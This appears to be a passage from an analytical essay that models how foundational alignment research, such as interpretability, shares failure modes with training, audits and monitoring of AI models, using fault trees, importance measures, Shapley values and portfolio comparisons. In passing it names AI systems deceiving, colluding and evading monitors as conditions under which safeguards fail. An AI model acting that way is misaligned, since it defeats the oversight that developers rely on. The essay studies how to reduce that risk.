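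Goodfire rewarded a model for avoiding hallucinations, using a detector that ran on a frozen copy of the model, and reports that the detector could still find hallucinations in the trained model. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own experiment and concerns a fault that the model had no obvious reason to hide. Goodfire also suggests using tools that need little compute during training and slower, more thorough ones for the final test.

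The three-state node shows when such separation is worthwhile. Suppose some safeguards use the shared result, while those that don't use it still fail with probability 0.4.

| Safeguards using the result | Risk if sound | Risk if flawed | Expected risk | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.0640 | – |
| One | 0.032 | 0.096 | 0.0544 | 50% |
| Two | 0.016 | 0.144 | 0.0528 | 37.5% |
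| Three | 0.008 | 0.216 | 0.0568 | 27% |

The expected risk is lowest when one safeguard does not use the research. Using the result in three safeguards instead of two lowers the risk by 0.008 if the result is sound and raises it by 0.072 if it is flawed, so adding the third reduces expected risk only if fewer than 10 per cent of delivered results are flawed.

Checking for flaws also works better when the teams do it separately. If each team has a 50% chance of spotting a flaw and going back to its old methods, the risk with three users falls to 0.0477. One central review with the same chance would lower it only to 0.0492.

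### Common tests for several software versions

The analysis of shared software debugging is a precedent for analyzing a shared research result. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, by Peter Popov and Bev Littlewood, considers two versions of a program that separate teams write and then debug. Popov and Littlewood assume that testers notice every failure a test triggers and that programmers fix every fault that caused it without adding new ones.

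For a given input, let ξ(t) be the probability that a randomly chosen version still fails on it after debugging with test suite t, and let ζ be the average of ξ(t) over all the suites the testers might have drawn.

1. If each version gets its own independently drawn suite, both fail with probability ζ².
2. If both get the same suite t, both fail with probability ξ(t)².
3. Averaging ξ(t)² over the possible suites gives ζ² + Var(ξ).

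The common suite therefore adds the variance to the probability of a joint failure. If a suite is equally likely to leave each version failing with probability 0.2 or 0.4, ζ is 0.3 and the variance is 0.01. Two versions then fail together with probability 0.10 after common testing and 0.09 after separate testing, the same figures as for two safeguards in the running example, with the test suite in place of the research. If each version failed with probability 0.4 before debugging, the two would fail together with probability 0.16 without any testing. The variance can be as high as 0.25, if ζ is 0.5 and each suite either fixes every version or leaves every version certain to fail. Both versions would then fail together with probability 0.5 after common testing, instead of 0.25 after separate testing.

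Common tests can still be worthwhile. Popov and Littlewood point out that if test suites take a lot of work to write but little to run, testers can run both suites on both versions. This makes the versions more alike but also removes more faults. The same holds for research that takes a lot of work to do but little to apply. Suppose two safeguards each fail with probability 0.4, two independent projects each produce a sound result with probability 0.5, and each sound result halves the failure probability of any safeguard that uses it. If each safeguard uses its own project, both fail with probability 0.09. If both safeguards use all sound results from the two projects, that probability falls to 0.0625.

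Their analysis of back-to-back testing is less comforting. Testers run two versions on the same inputs and investigate whenever the outputs differ, so they don't need to know the right answer. In the worst case, versions that fail together always give the same wrong output, and the test misses the failure. If each version fails with probability 0.3 and both fail together with probability 0.10, perfect debugging of the disagreements lowers each version's failure probability to 0.10, but the pair still fails with probability 0.10 because the joint failures remain. An AI developer that treats agreement between audits and monitoring as confirmation has the same problem if both rely on the same faulty readout.

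Under these assumptions, testing never makes a version worse, so the formulas cover only sound results. Popov and Littlewood mention the flawed case, in which someone gives every team the same wrong instruction and every version then fails on the inputs that instruction affects, but they leave the detailed modelling to future work.

### Seven techniques and their common weaknesses

Dung and Mai look for common weaknesses among alignment techniques directly. They consider seven:

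- reinforcement learning from human feedback;
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model;
- debate between AI systems in front of a human judge;
- representation engineering, which finds and changes the internal representations of concepts such as honesty;
- iterated amplification, in which a human splits hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can do;
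- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.

For each technique they ask which of seven conditions would give it a non-negligible chance of failing. These are the totals from their table.

| Condition | Techniques exposed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training generalises in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |
| Capabilities become extreme or advance in jumps | 4 | 1 |
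| Strong deceptive tendencies emerge early in training | 4 | 0 |
| Something triggers emergent misalignment | 4 | 0 |
| Judging an output is not much easier than producing it | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude | 3 | 1 |
| Developers can't or won't pay the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |

The first condition applies to every technique except Scientist AI, which does not rely on alignment training. The others all depend on a model behaving well in situations unlike those it was trained on.

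Dung and Mai reasoned from the literature and from the design of each technique. They ran no experiments and call the analysis "highly exploratory". Each entry in their table is a yes-or-no judgement, so the totals are not correlations and can't be used to calculate a joint failure probability. The table and the text are also inconsistent in places. Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in the table, but describe it as prone to both in the text. In one passage they write that representation engineering is not prone to dangerous generalisation, although they list that failure mode for it in both the table and the detailed discussion.

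The study covers training and design methods and deliberately leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations. It is therefore relevant to what happens within the running example's alignment-training safeguard, but not to how training, audits and monitoring depend on each other.

A table of shared weaknesses suggests where to look for shared benefits, though it doesn't establish them. If six techniques fail for the same reason and more knowledge could remove it, one finding could improve all six. Generalisation is the best candidate because it is the only condition in the table that threatens all six techniques, and because Dung and Mai trace the problem to poor understanding of why models generalise as they do.

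The gain from solving generalisation may be smaller for current practice. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation fit today's training methods best, but they share four weaknesses besides generalisation. If each of the five had an independent 10 per cent chance of arising (an invented figure), the chance of at least one arising would be 41 per cent. Solving generalisation would lower that only to 34 per cent.

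Foundational research might also help with deception and emergent misalignment. It can't make developers willing to pay for safety, or remove all the difficulty of judging outputs, which depends partly on the task. If researchers understood networks better, sudden jumps in capability might even become more likely. If developers trusted a flawed theory of generalisation, it would mislead the users of the same six techniques that a sound theory would help.

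### An arrow from the research to the hazard

Every risk so far has been conditional on a dangerous model existing. To represent effects on capabilities and deployment, the analyst adds a node for the frequency of the hazard, meaning how often developers build or deploy such a model, and draws an arrow from R to it. The expected number of harms is this frequency times the probability that all the safeguards fail.

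A sound result lowers that probability from 0.064 to 0.008, so in the redundant arrangement the hazard would have to become eight times as frequent to cancel the benefit. For three equal safeguards, that factor is (a/b)³, which falls quickly as b approaches a.

| b (with a = 0.4) | Threshold, redundant | Threshold, series |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8.0 | 1.61 |
| 0.25 | 4.1 | 1.36 |
| 0.30 | 2.4 | 1.19 |
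| 0.35 | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| 0.38 | 1.2 | 1.03 |

The factor of eight is therefore less reassuring than it looks. If low-effort prompting tools had already brought every a down to 0.25, a result with b = 0.2 would be worth having only if the hazard less than doubled. If one delivered result in five is flawed, a 29 per cent increase in the hazard cancels the average benefit. The research could also speed up capabilities without delivering any safety benefit, because researchers publish along the way. In that case, the threshold is a factor of 1.8 if all delivered results are sound and 1.13 with the three-state probabilities.

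Faster progress would also increase risk by bringing the deadline forward. In the earlier example, moving the deadline from 2031 to 2028 lowers r from 0.6 to 0.3. That would raise the risk per dangerous model from 0.030 to 0.047, even if the number of such models did not increase.

Research can also affect risk by changing how widely developers deploy their models. Suppose a developer believes its safeguards have improved and deploys dangerous models more widely, accepting eight times the hazard, until the risk it thinks it is taking returns to the old level. If the result is sound, the developer gets wider deployment with the same number of harms. If the result is flawed, it causes 27 times as many harms as it would have without the research, because the hazard is eight times as frequent and all the safeguards fail together 3.4 times as often. Few developers would compensate so exactly.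 Nanda describes Anthropic's use of interpretability in its system cards (the reports that accompany a new model) as "experimental and non-load-bearing", which suggests that the effect on deployment is still weak. It would grow as the tools became more convincing, even if they were not more reliable.

### The dispute over capabilities

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much their work advances capabilities. The best-known example dates from 2022. Anthropic had described *induction heads*, parts of a language model that recognise a repeated pattern and continue it. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) recounts how this work inspired the designers of an architecture called H3. In a standard language model, the computation needed for attention grows as n², where n is the length of the text. H3's grows as n log n, so it needs much less computation for long texts. A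 later architecture, Hyena, drew on the same research.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives a longer list, including a 2013 method for explaining image classifiers that led to a state-of-the-art classifier, and a discovery about how vision models store information that improved those models. Potts is defending the field against the charge that it is useless, so he counts informal analysis generously. He admits that he cannot point to a comparable success for safety. That is less true since the 2026 audits of Claude models, but the capability examples are older and more numerous. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Huang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) presents the same methods as ways to improve alignment, capability and efficiency. Goodfire also expects one set of techniques to make training better aligned and more efficient, though it has a commercial interest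 in that claim.

However, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) observe in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* that most capability advances came from broad insights and trial and error, and that interpreting particular networks had contributed very little. A commenter on the H3 case knew of no capability advance from interpretability that had lasted as models grew. Stephen Casper, one of several researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, said that methods for making networks more interpretable usually make them perform worse.

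Those judgements are from 2023, when the tools were too weak to help either alignment or capabilities. A contributor who signed as Lucius argued forcefully that alignment requires understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand, and that such understanding could bring massive capability gains. Hobbhahn and Chan also expect the benefits to alignment and capabilities to grow roughly in proportion. Nanda agreed at the time that real understanding would help both, but considered it far better on balance than most capabilities work.

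If the hazard grows in proportion to the improvement in safeguards, whether the research reduces risk depends on how the safeguards are arranged. Suppose halving *a*, each safeguard's failure probability, from 0.4 to 0.2 doubles the number of dangerous models. In the redundant arrangement, the expected harm still falls to a quarter, because the failure probability is halved for each of three safeguards while the hazard doubles only once. In the series arrangement, it rises by 24 per cent. People who agree about the research can therefore disagree about its value because they assume different arrangements.

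Another commenter on the H3 case argued that capability researchers would exploit any advance first, because there are more of them and their problem is easier. The reply was that one more route to a goal adds little when many already exist, while a single workable route to a hard goal could be very valuable. Neither argument comes with measurements.

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case whether to publish, and first showing work with high capability potential to a few trusted people and organisations. Nate Soares would go further and keep findings within a community committed to not using them for capabilities. In the network, secrecy weakens the arrow from R to the hazard, but it probably also lowers uptake and leaves fewer outsiders who could notice that a trusted result is flawed.

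## Comparing foundational research with work on single safeguards

Even if foundational research reduces risk, a funder has to compare it with alternatives such as a better audit or an extra safeguard. Risk analysts often start with *importance measures*, which score each part of a system by its effect on the risk. In the running example, every safeguard scores higher than the research, although the research may be the better investment.

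### Three importance measures

The NRC's glossary of risk terms includes three measures that matter here:

- *Fussell-Vesely importance* is the fraction of the risk that would disappear if an event never happened.
- *Risk achievement worth* is the risk if the event always happened, divided by the current risk. (Some analysts use the difference instead of the ratio.)
- *Birnbaum importance* is the change in risk per unit of change in the event's probability. The risk changes in a straight line with that probability, so this is the risk if the event always happened minus the risk if it never did.

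| Event | Risk if it never happens | Risk if it always happens | Fussell-Vesely | Achievement worth | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safeguard fails | 0 | 0.100 | 1 | 2.78 | 0.100 |
| Research result missing | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.78 | 1.78 | 0.056 |

In the redundant arrangement, a single perfect safeguard would prevent all harm, so each safeguard has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1. A safeguard that always failed would raise the risk from 0.036 to 0.10, the same risk as with a cancelled audit. For the research, the corresponding extremes are certain delivery and certain non-delivery.

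*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommends achievement worth for deciding which parts of a plant most need maintenance and reliability checks. For choosing improvements, it instead proposes *risk reduction worth*, which carries the same information as Fussell-Vesely importance. Expressed as a ratio, risk reduction worth is 4.5 for the research (0.036 / 0.008) and infinite for each safeguard.

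Fussell-Vesely importance has a second definition. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) describes it as the probability that a component's failure contributed, given that the system failed. The two definitions agree for the safeguards but not for the research. Of 1,000 dangerous models, 36 cause harm. The research result is missing in 32 of these cases. Its absence contributes to at least one safeguard's failure in about 30, and having the result would have prevented the harm in 28. The second definition therefore gives 0.84 and the NRC's gives 0.78. A funder needs the NRC's version, because the research would have prevented only those 28 harms.

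### Perfect safeguards and achievable projects

No project will make an audit infallible, but Fussell-Vesely scores a safeguard by the share of harm a perfect version would prevent, whether or not anyone could build one. A fourth safeguard that failed 99 times in 100, independently of the others, would therefore also score 1.

A more realistic project might bring one safeguard's failure probability to 0.2 whether or not the research delivers. The risk would then be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.020, a reduction of 0.016. Making the research certain to deliver would instead reduce the risk by 0.028. Certain delivery is also unrealistic, but the comparison shows that the ranking depends on how much improvement the analyst assumes for each item.

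It also depends on how finely the analyst divides the system. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) summarises a 1985 paper by Schmidt and colleagues, who put this decision before the choice of measure. In the running example's fault tree, each safeguard's failure combines two basic events, its own fault Iᵢ and the dependent fault Cᵢ. Removing C₁ brings the first safeguard's failure probability to 0.2 in all cases, which lowers the top event's probability of 0.036 by 0.016, for a Fussell-Vesely score of 0.44. Each of the other safeguard faults also scores 0.44, so the missing result has the highest score at this level.

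Importance measures can also give conflicting rankings. In the series arrangement, the research scores slightly higher than a safeguard on Fussell-Vesely importance (0.23 against 0.21) but lower on achievement worth (1.23 against 1.57). *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) reports a similar conflict in a system that needs two of its three components to work, where Birnbaum importance and a covariance-based measure tend to rank the components in opposite orders.

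Fixed thresholds do not solve the problem. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC chairman, mentions a rule that classes an item as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.1. By that rule, the research and all three safeguards are highly significant. The committee considers such thresholds somewhat arbitrary and prefers to judge a decision by how much it changes the overall risk, wherever analysts can calculate that change.

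Birnbaum importance comes closest to that. Multiplied by the change a project can achieve, it gives the saving. Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, recommend using it together with the failure probability p instead of combining achievement worth with Fussell-Vesely importance. They show that the latter two are tied together by

achievement worth ≈ 1 + Fussell-Vesely × (1/p − 1),

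so anyone who knows p learns nothing new from the second measure. The formula gives the correct 1.78 for the missing result but 3.33 instead of 2.78 for a safeguard. It applies to basic events, whose probabilities do not depend on other events, whereas a safeguard's failure depends partly on the research.

That dependence also limits the use of Birnbaum importance for safeguards. Its value of 0.10 holds only if a project improves the safeguard equally with and without the research result. Three projects could each lower a safeguard's average failure probability from 0.3 to 0.2 and still save different amounts:

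- lowering it by 0.1 in both states saves 0.010;
- lowering it by 0.2 only when the result is missing saves 0.016;
- lowering it by 0.2 only when the result has arrived saves 0.004.

The other two safeguards are four times as likely to fail together if the foundational research doesn't produce its result, so an audit improvement that works without the result prevents four times as much harm as one that works only with it. A funder who supports both kinds of work should therefore prefer audit projects that would still help if the research failed.

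### Group scores and Shapley values

Importance measures usually score one item at a time, but the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards points out that a group of components can matter even if no single member does. In the series arrangement, removing one dependent fault saves 0.036, so the three single scores add up to 0.108, but removing all three faults saves 0.148. In the redundant arrangement, each removal saves 0.016, which adds up to 0.048, but removing all three saves only 0.028. Certain delivery saves the same amount, since a delivered result removes all three dependent faults.

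Joint importance, the test for substitutes and complements, can also be applied to the research and a safeguard. The research's Birnbaum importance of 0.056 would rise to 0.12 if the developer cancelled the audit and fall to zero if the audit were perfect.

Neither measure divides a joint gain among the safeguards that produced it. Shapley values do. As *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) explains, they were designed to attribute a team's economic output to its members. For the research, the team is the three safeguards that use the result, and the output is the fall in risk when the result arrives, from 0.064 to 0.008. The calculation has three steps:

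1. Take one order in which the safeguards could adopt the result, and record how much each adoption lowers the risk. The first lowers it by 0.032, the second by 0.016 and the third by 0.008.
2. Repeat this for all six possible orders.
3. Average each safeguard's gains.

Every safeguard comes first, second and third equally often, so each gets (0.032 + 0.016 + 0.008) / 3 = 0.0187. The three shares add up to the total gain of 0.056, whereas the separate gains add up to 0.096.

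*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) lists four properties, and only this method has all four. The shares add up to the total. Members that contribute equally to every possible team get equal shares, and a member that never contributes gets nothing. If the analyst adds two outputs, their shares add as well, so the analyst can calculate the shares for each state of the research and then average them. With r = 0.5, the research saves 0.028 in expectation, and each safeguard's share is 0.0093.

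Shapley values are more informative when the safeguards differ. Suppose, as in an earlier variant, that the result leaves training unchanged but lowers the failure probabilities of the audit and monitoring to 0.1 each. When the result arrives, the risk falls by 0.060. Training's share of this reduction is zero. Applying the result to the audit lowers the risk by 0.048 if it is done before monitoring is improved and by 0.012 if it is done afterwards, so the audit's share is the average, 0.030. Monitoring has the same share.

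*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the method to AI risk by dividing the risk of an extreme event, measured relative to a safe baseline, among the individual actions of several AI agents. Other versions divide uncertainty instead of risk by measuring how much of an output's variance each input explains. They show which inputs account for the variation in an outcome, but not which project would lower the risk most. *A variance-based importance index for systems with dependent components* (2024) favours a related measure, the coefficient of determination, for systems whose components depend on one another. When the outcome is whether harm occurs in the running example, this measure is 8.7 per cent for each safeguard and 2.3 per cent for the research. The research scores low because harm is unlikely whether or not the research succeeds.

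Jackson and colleagues also suggest using Shapley values to check whether a model is internally coherent. If the order of importance stays the same when different experts supply the inputs, the model is at least coherent, though it may still be wrong.

### A budget choice

Suppose a funder can afford one of four projects. The current risk is 0.036, and the sizes of the improvements, like the rest of the example, are illustrative.

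| Project | Risk afterwards | Saving | Rise in r that would save as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise r from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.0248 | 0.0112 | 0.20 |
| Lower one safeguard's failure probability by 0.1 in both states | 0.0260 | 0.0100 | 0.18 |
| Add an independent safeguard that fails half the time | 0.0180 | 0.0180 | 0.32 |
| Add a safeguard that fails with probability 0.7 without the result and 0.3 with it | 0.0236 | 0.0124 | 0.22 |

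The last column comes from the Birnbaum importance of the research. Raising r by Δ saves 0.056Δ. Improving one safeguard, say the audit, saves 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.010. The two are equal if

Δ = 0.010 / 0.056 ≈ 0.18.

A research grant therefore has to raise the delivery probability by 18 percentage points to match the audit project. That is a lot to expect of one grant, particularly if other funders already support the field.

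Both new safeguards fail half the time on average, but the independent one prevents 45 per cent more harm. The safeguard that depends on the research is weakest when the result is missing, which is when most of the harm occurs. An analyst who treated all failures as independent would value both safeguards at 0.0135, but would still rank the other projects in the same order, with the independent safeguard first, then the research (0.0094) and then the audit (0.0090). The two models therefore disagree only about where to rank the dependent safeguard. Jackson and colleagues regard agreement on ranking as a good sign even when models disagree about the size of the risk.

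The reductions in risk are not additive either. Together, the research and the audit project reduce risk by 0.0188, less than the 0.0212 obtained by adding their separate reductions. The research's Shapley value is 0.0100, but a funder who has already paid for the audit project should count only the further reduction of 0.0088 that the research would bring. Shapley values divide credit among projects that will all be carried out, so they are a poor guide to whether to fund one of them.

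### An extra safeguard and the value of research

The overlap is larger when the funder adds a redundant safeguard. Once the independent safeguard is in place, the risk is 0.018, and raising r from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers it by 0.0056 instead of 0.0112. The research still lowers the remaining risk by 31 per cent, but that risk is half as large. Successful research likewise lowers the value of the extra safeguard.

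Laitonen and Niemelä, who work for Finland's nuclear regulator, give an engineering example that also shows how relative measures can hide this effect. A pump, a valve and a pipe in series fail with a combined probability of 0.0101. Adding a second pump and valve in parallel lowers the probability to 0.000021. The first pump's Birnbaum importance drops from 1 to 0.0011 because its failure no longer disables the system. The pipe's Birnbaum importance stays at 1, but its achievement worth rises from 99 to 47,400 because the rest of the risk has almost disappeared. Someone who looked only at that ratio might think the pipe had become more dangerous.

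If the new safeguard depends on the research, the research keeps more of its value, and raising r to 0.7 reduces the risk by 0.0085. The independent safeguard is still the better choice unless r exceeds 0.89. At r = 0.7, the risk is 0.0124 with the independent safeguard and 0.0151 with the dependent one, even though the dependent one has a lower average failure probability (0.42 versus 0.5).

### Cost and delay

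The comparison so far assumes that the projects cost the same. The research saves 12 per cent more than the audit project, so if it costs over 12 per cent more, the audit project saves more per unit of money. The estimates behind the two savings are much too uncertain to settle a comparison this close.

In *Bayesian approach for safety barrier portfolio optimization*, Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2017) criticise analysts who choose projects by importance and consider cost only afterwards. In their example of a nuclear plant's airlock, a calibration test costing 30 units would divide a valve's failure probability by 10, and a sensor costing 40 units would divide it by 100. Together they would cost 60 units rather than 70, and divide the probability by 10,000 rather than 1,000. The valve's importance score does not reflect the cost or effect of either measure, or of combining them.

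They propose comparing whole portfolios instead. Suppose the research costs 3 units, the audit project 3 and the independent safeguard 5 (invented costs).

| Budget | Best portfolio | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Research | 0.0248 |
| 5 | New safeguard | 0.0180 |
| 6 | Research and audit project | 0.0172 |
| 8 | Research and new safeguard | 0.0124 |
| 11 | All three | 0.0086 |

With 6 units, a funder who always bought the project with the largest saving would take the new safeguard and leave one unit unspent, although the research and the audit project together would leave slightly less risk. *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems* (2017), by the same team, reports that its portfolios left considerably less risk in the airlock than selection by importance measures did, at several levels of cost. This is one case study by the developers of the method,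 but simple arithmetic shows that choosing projects one at a time can miss the best combination.

Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2019) also calculate a *core index* in *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for the prevention of time-dependent accident scenarios*. The index is the share of undominated portfolios that include a given measure. A portfolio is undominated if no other is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Among the five portfolios in the table, the index is 0.8 for the research, 0.6 for the new safeguard and 0.4 for the audit project. The research scores highest mainly because its cost in this example is low. If it cost 6 units, it would be in none of the best portfolios for budgets below 9.

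The 2019 paper extends the method to risks that change over time, which matters because research takes longer to have an effect. Suppose one dangerous model appears every year for ten years. The audit project takes effect in the second year, and extra research funding takes effect in the fifth. The audit project then reduces the risk from nine models and prevents 0.090 harms in expectation. The research reduces the risk from six and prevents 0.067, so its break-even rise in r increases from 0.18 to 0.27. If one dangerous model continued to appear each year, the research would need 29 years to catch up.

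The audit project leaves less risk in years two to four and the research leaves less from year five, so neither project dominates the other. Mancuso and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may focus on the periods when harm is most likely. A funder who expects dangerous models within three years should disregard research that will take four years.

The comparison can reverse depending on how long each project's results stay useful. If the audit project goes out of date after six years of use, it prevents only 0.060 harms over the decade. Foundational findings may last longer than tools made for one generation of models.

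The time horizon has a similar effect in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026), which weakens the controls on a warehouse robot and a banking agent one at a time. Over short periods, risk is most sensitive to detection controls and, for the robot, response controls. Governance has a noticeable effect only over longer periods. A short test of this kind would probably undervalue research too, because research also takes time to affect risk.

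### The case for each kind of work

Foundational research has its greatest advantage where many safeguards could use the result. With three redundant safeguards, raising r by 0.2 reduces the overall failure probability 12 per cent more than lowering one safeguard's failure probability by 0.1 does. With six, the difference is 53 per cent. The advantage grows faster when the safeguards are in series. If a and b are a tenth as large, at 0.04 and 0.02, and the single-safeguard project lowers one failure probability by 0.01, the research achieves 1.2 times the project's reduction with three safeguards and 2.4 times with six. A published result could also help several developers at once, whereas a better audit at one company helps others only if the company shares the method and their models are similar enough.

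Murray and colleagues expect quantitative risk models to reveal bottlenecks, such as a single AI capability that opens up several routes to harm, so that developers can concentrate on them. Poor understanding of neural networks may be a similar bottleneck for defenders. If auditors cannot improve their audit because nobody knows how models represent deception, the table's second project cannot be done at any price, and the funder's actual alternative to research is a much smaller gain.

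The argument for diverse safeguards is that they still help if the research fails. The state in which the research result is missing accounts for 0.032 of the current risk of 0.036. An independent safeguard halves the risk whether or not the result exists, and it does so as soon as it is running.

The independent safeguard also protects against flawed results. In the earlier example with three states, one delivered result in five is flawed and developers trust it anyway, so the risk is 0.0568. If extra funding raises the delivery probability by 0.2 without changing the share of flawed results, it reduces the risk by only 0.0029. The independent safeguard reduces it by 0.0284, nearly ten times as much. This comparison favours the safeguard more strongly than any other here, but it depends on an invented share of flawed results, which nobody has measured.

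The main weakness of this case is that independence is hard to achieve, as the experiments with separately written software showed. A second monitor trained on the same data as the first would probably miss many of the same attacks. A strict limit on which computer systems the model can reach is a better candidate, since it doesn't rely on a theory of how networks form goals. However, the new safeguard does not have to be fully independent. It reduces the current risk by a fraction equal to the probability that it holds when the other three have failed. That probability is 0.5 for the independent safeguard and 0.34 for the one that depends on the research. Raising r to 0.7 reduces the risk by 31 per cent, so at equal cost any new safeguard that stops more than 31 per cent of the cases the others miss is the better choice.

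Developers could estimate this percentage by testing a proposed safeguard on cases that got past the existing three. At a risk of 0.036, they would need about 1,400 test cases to obtain 50 that got past all three.
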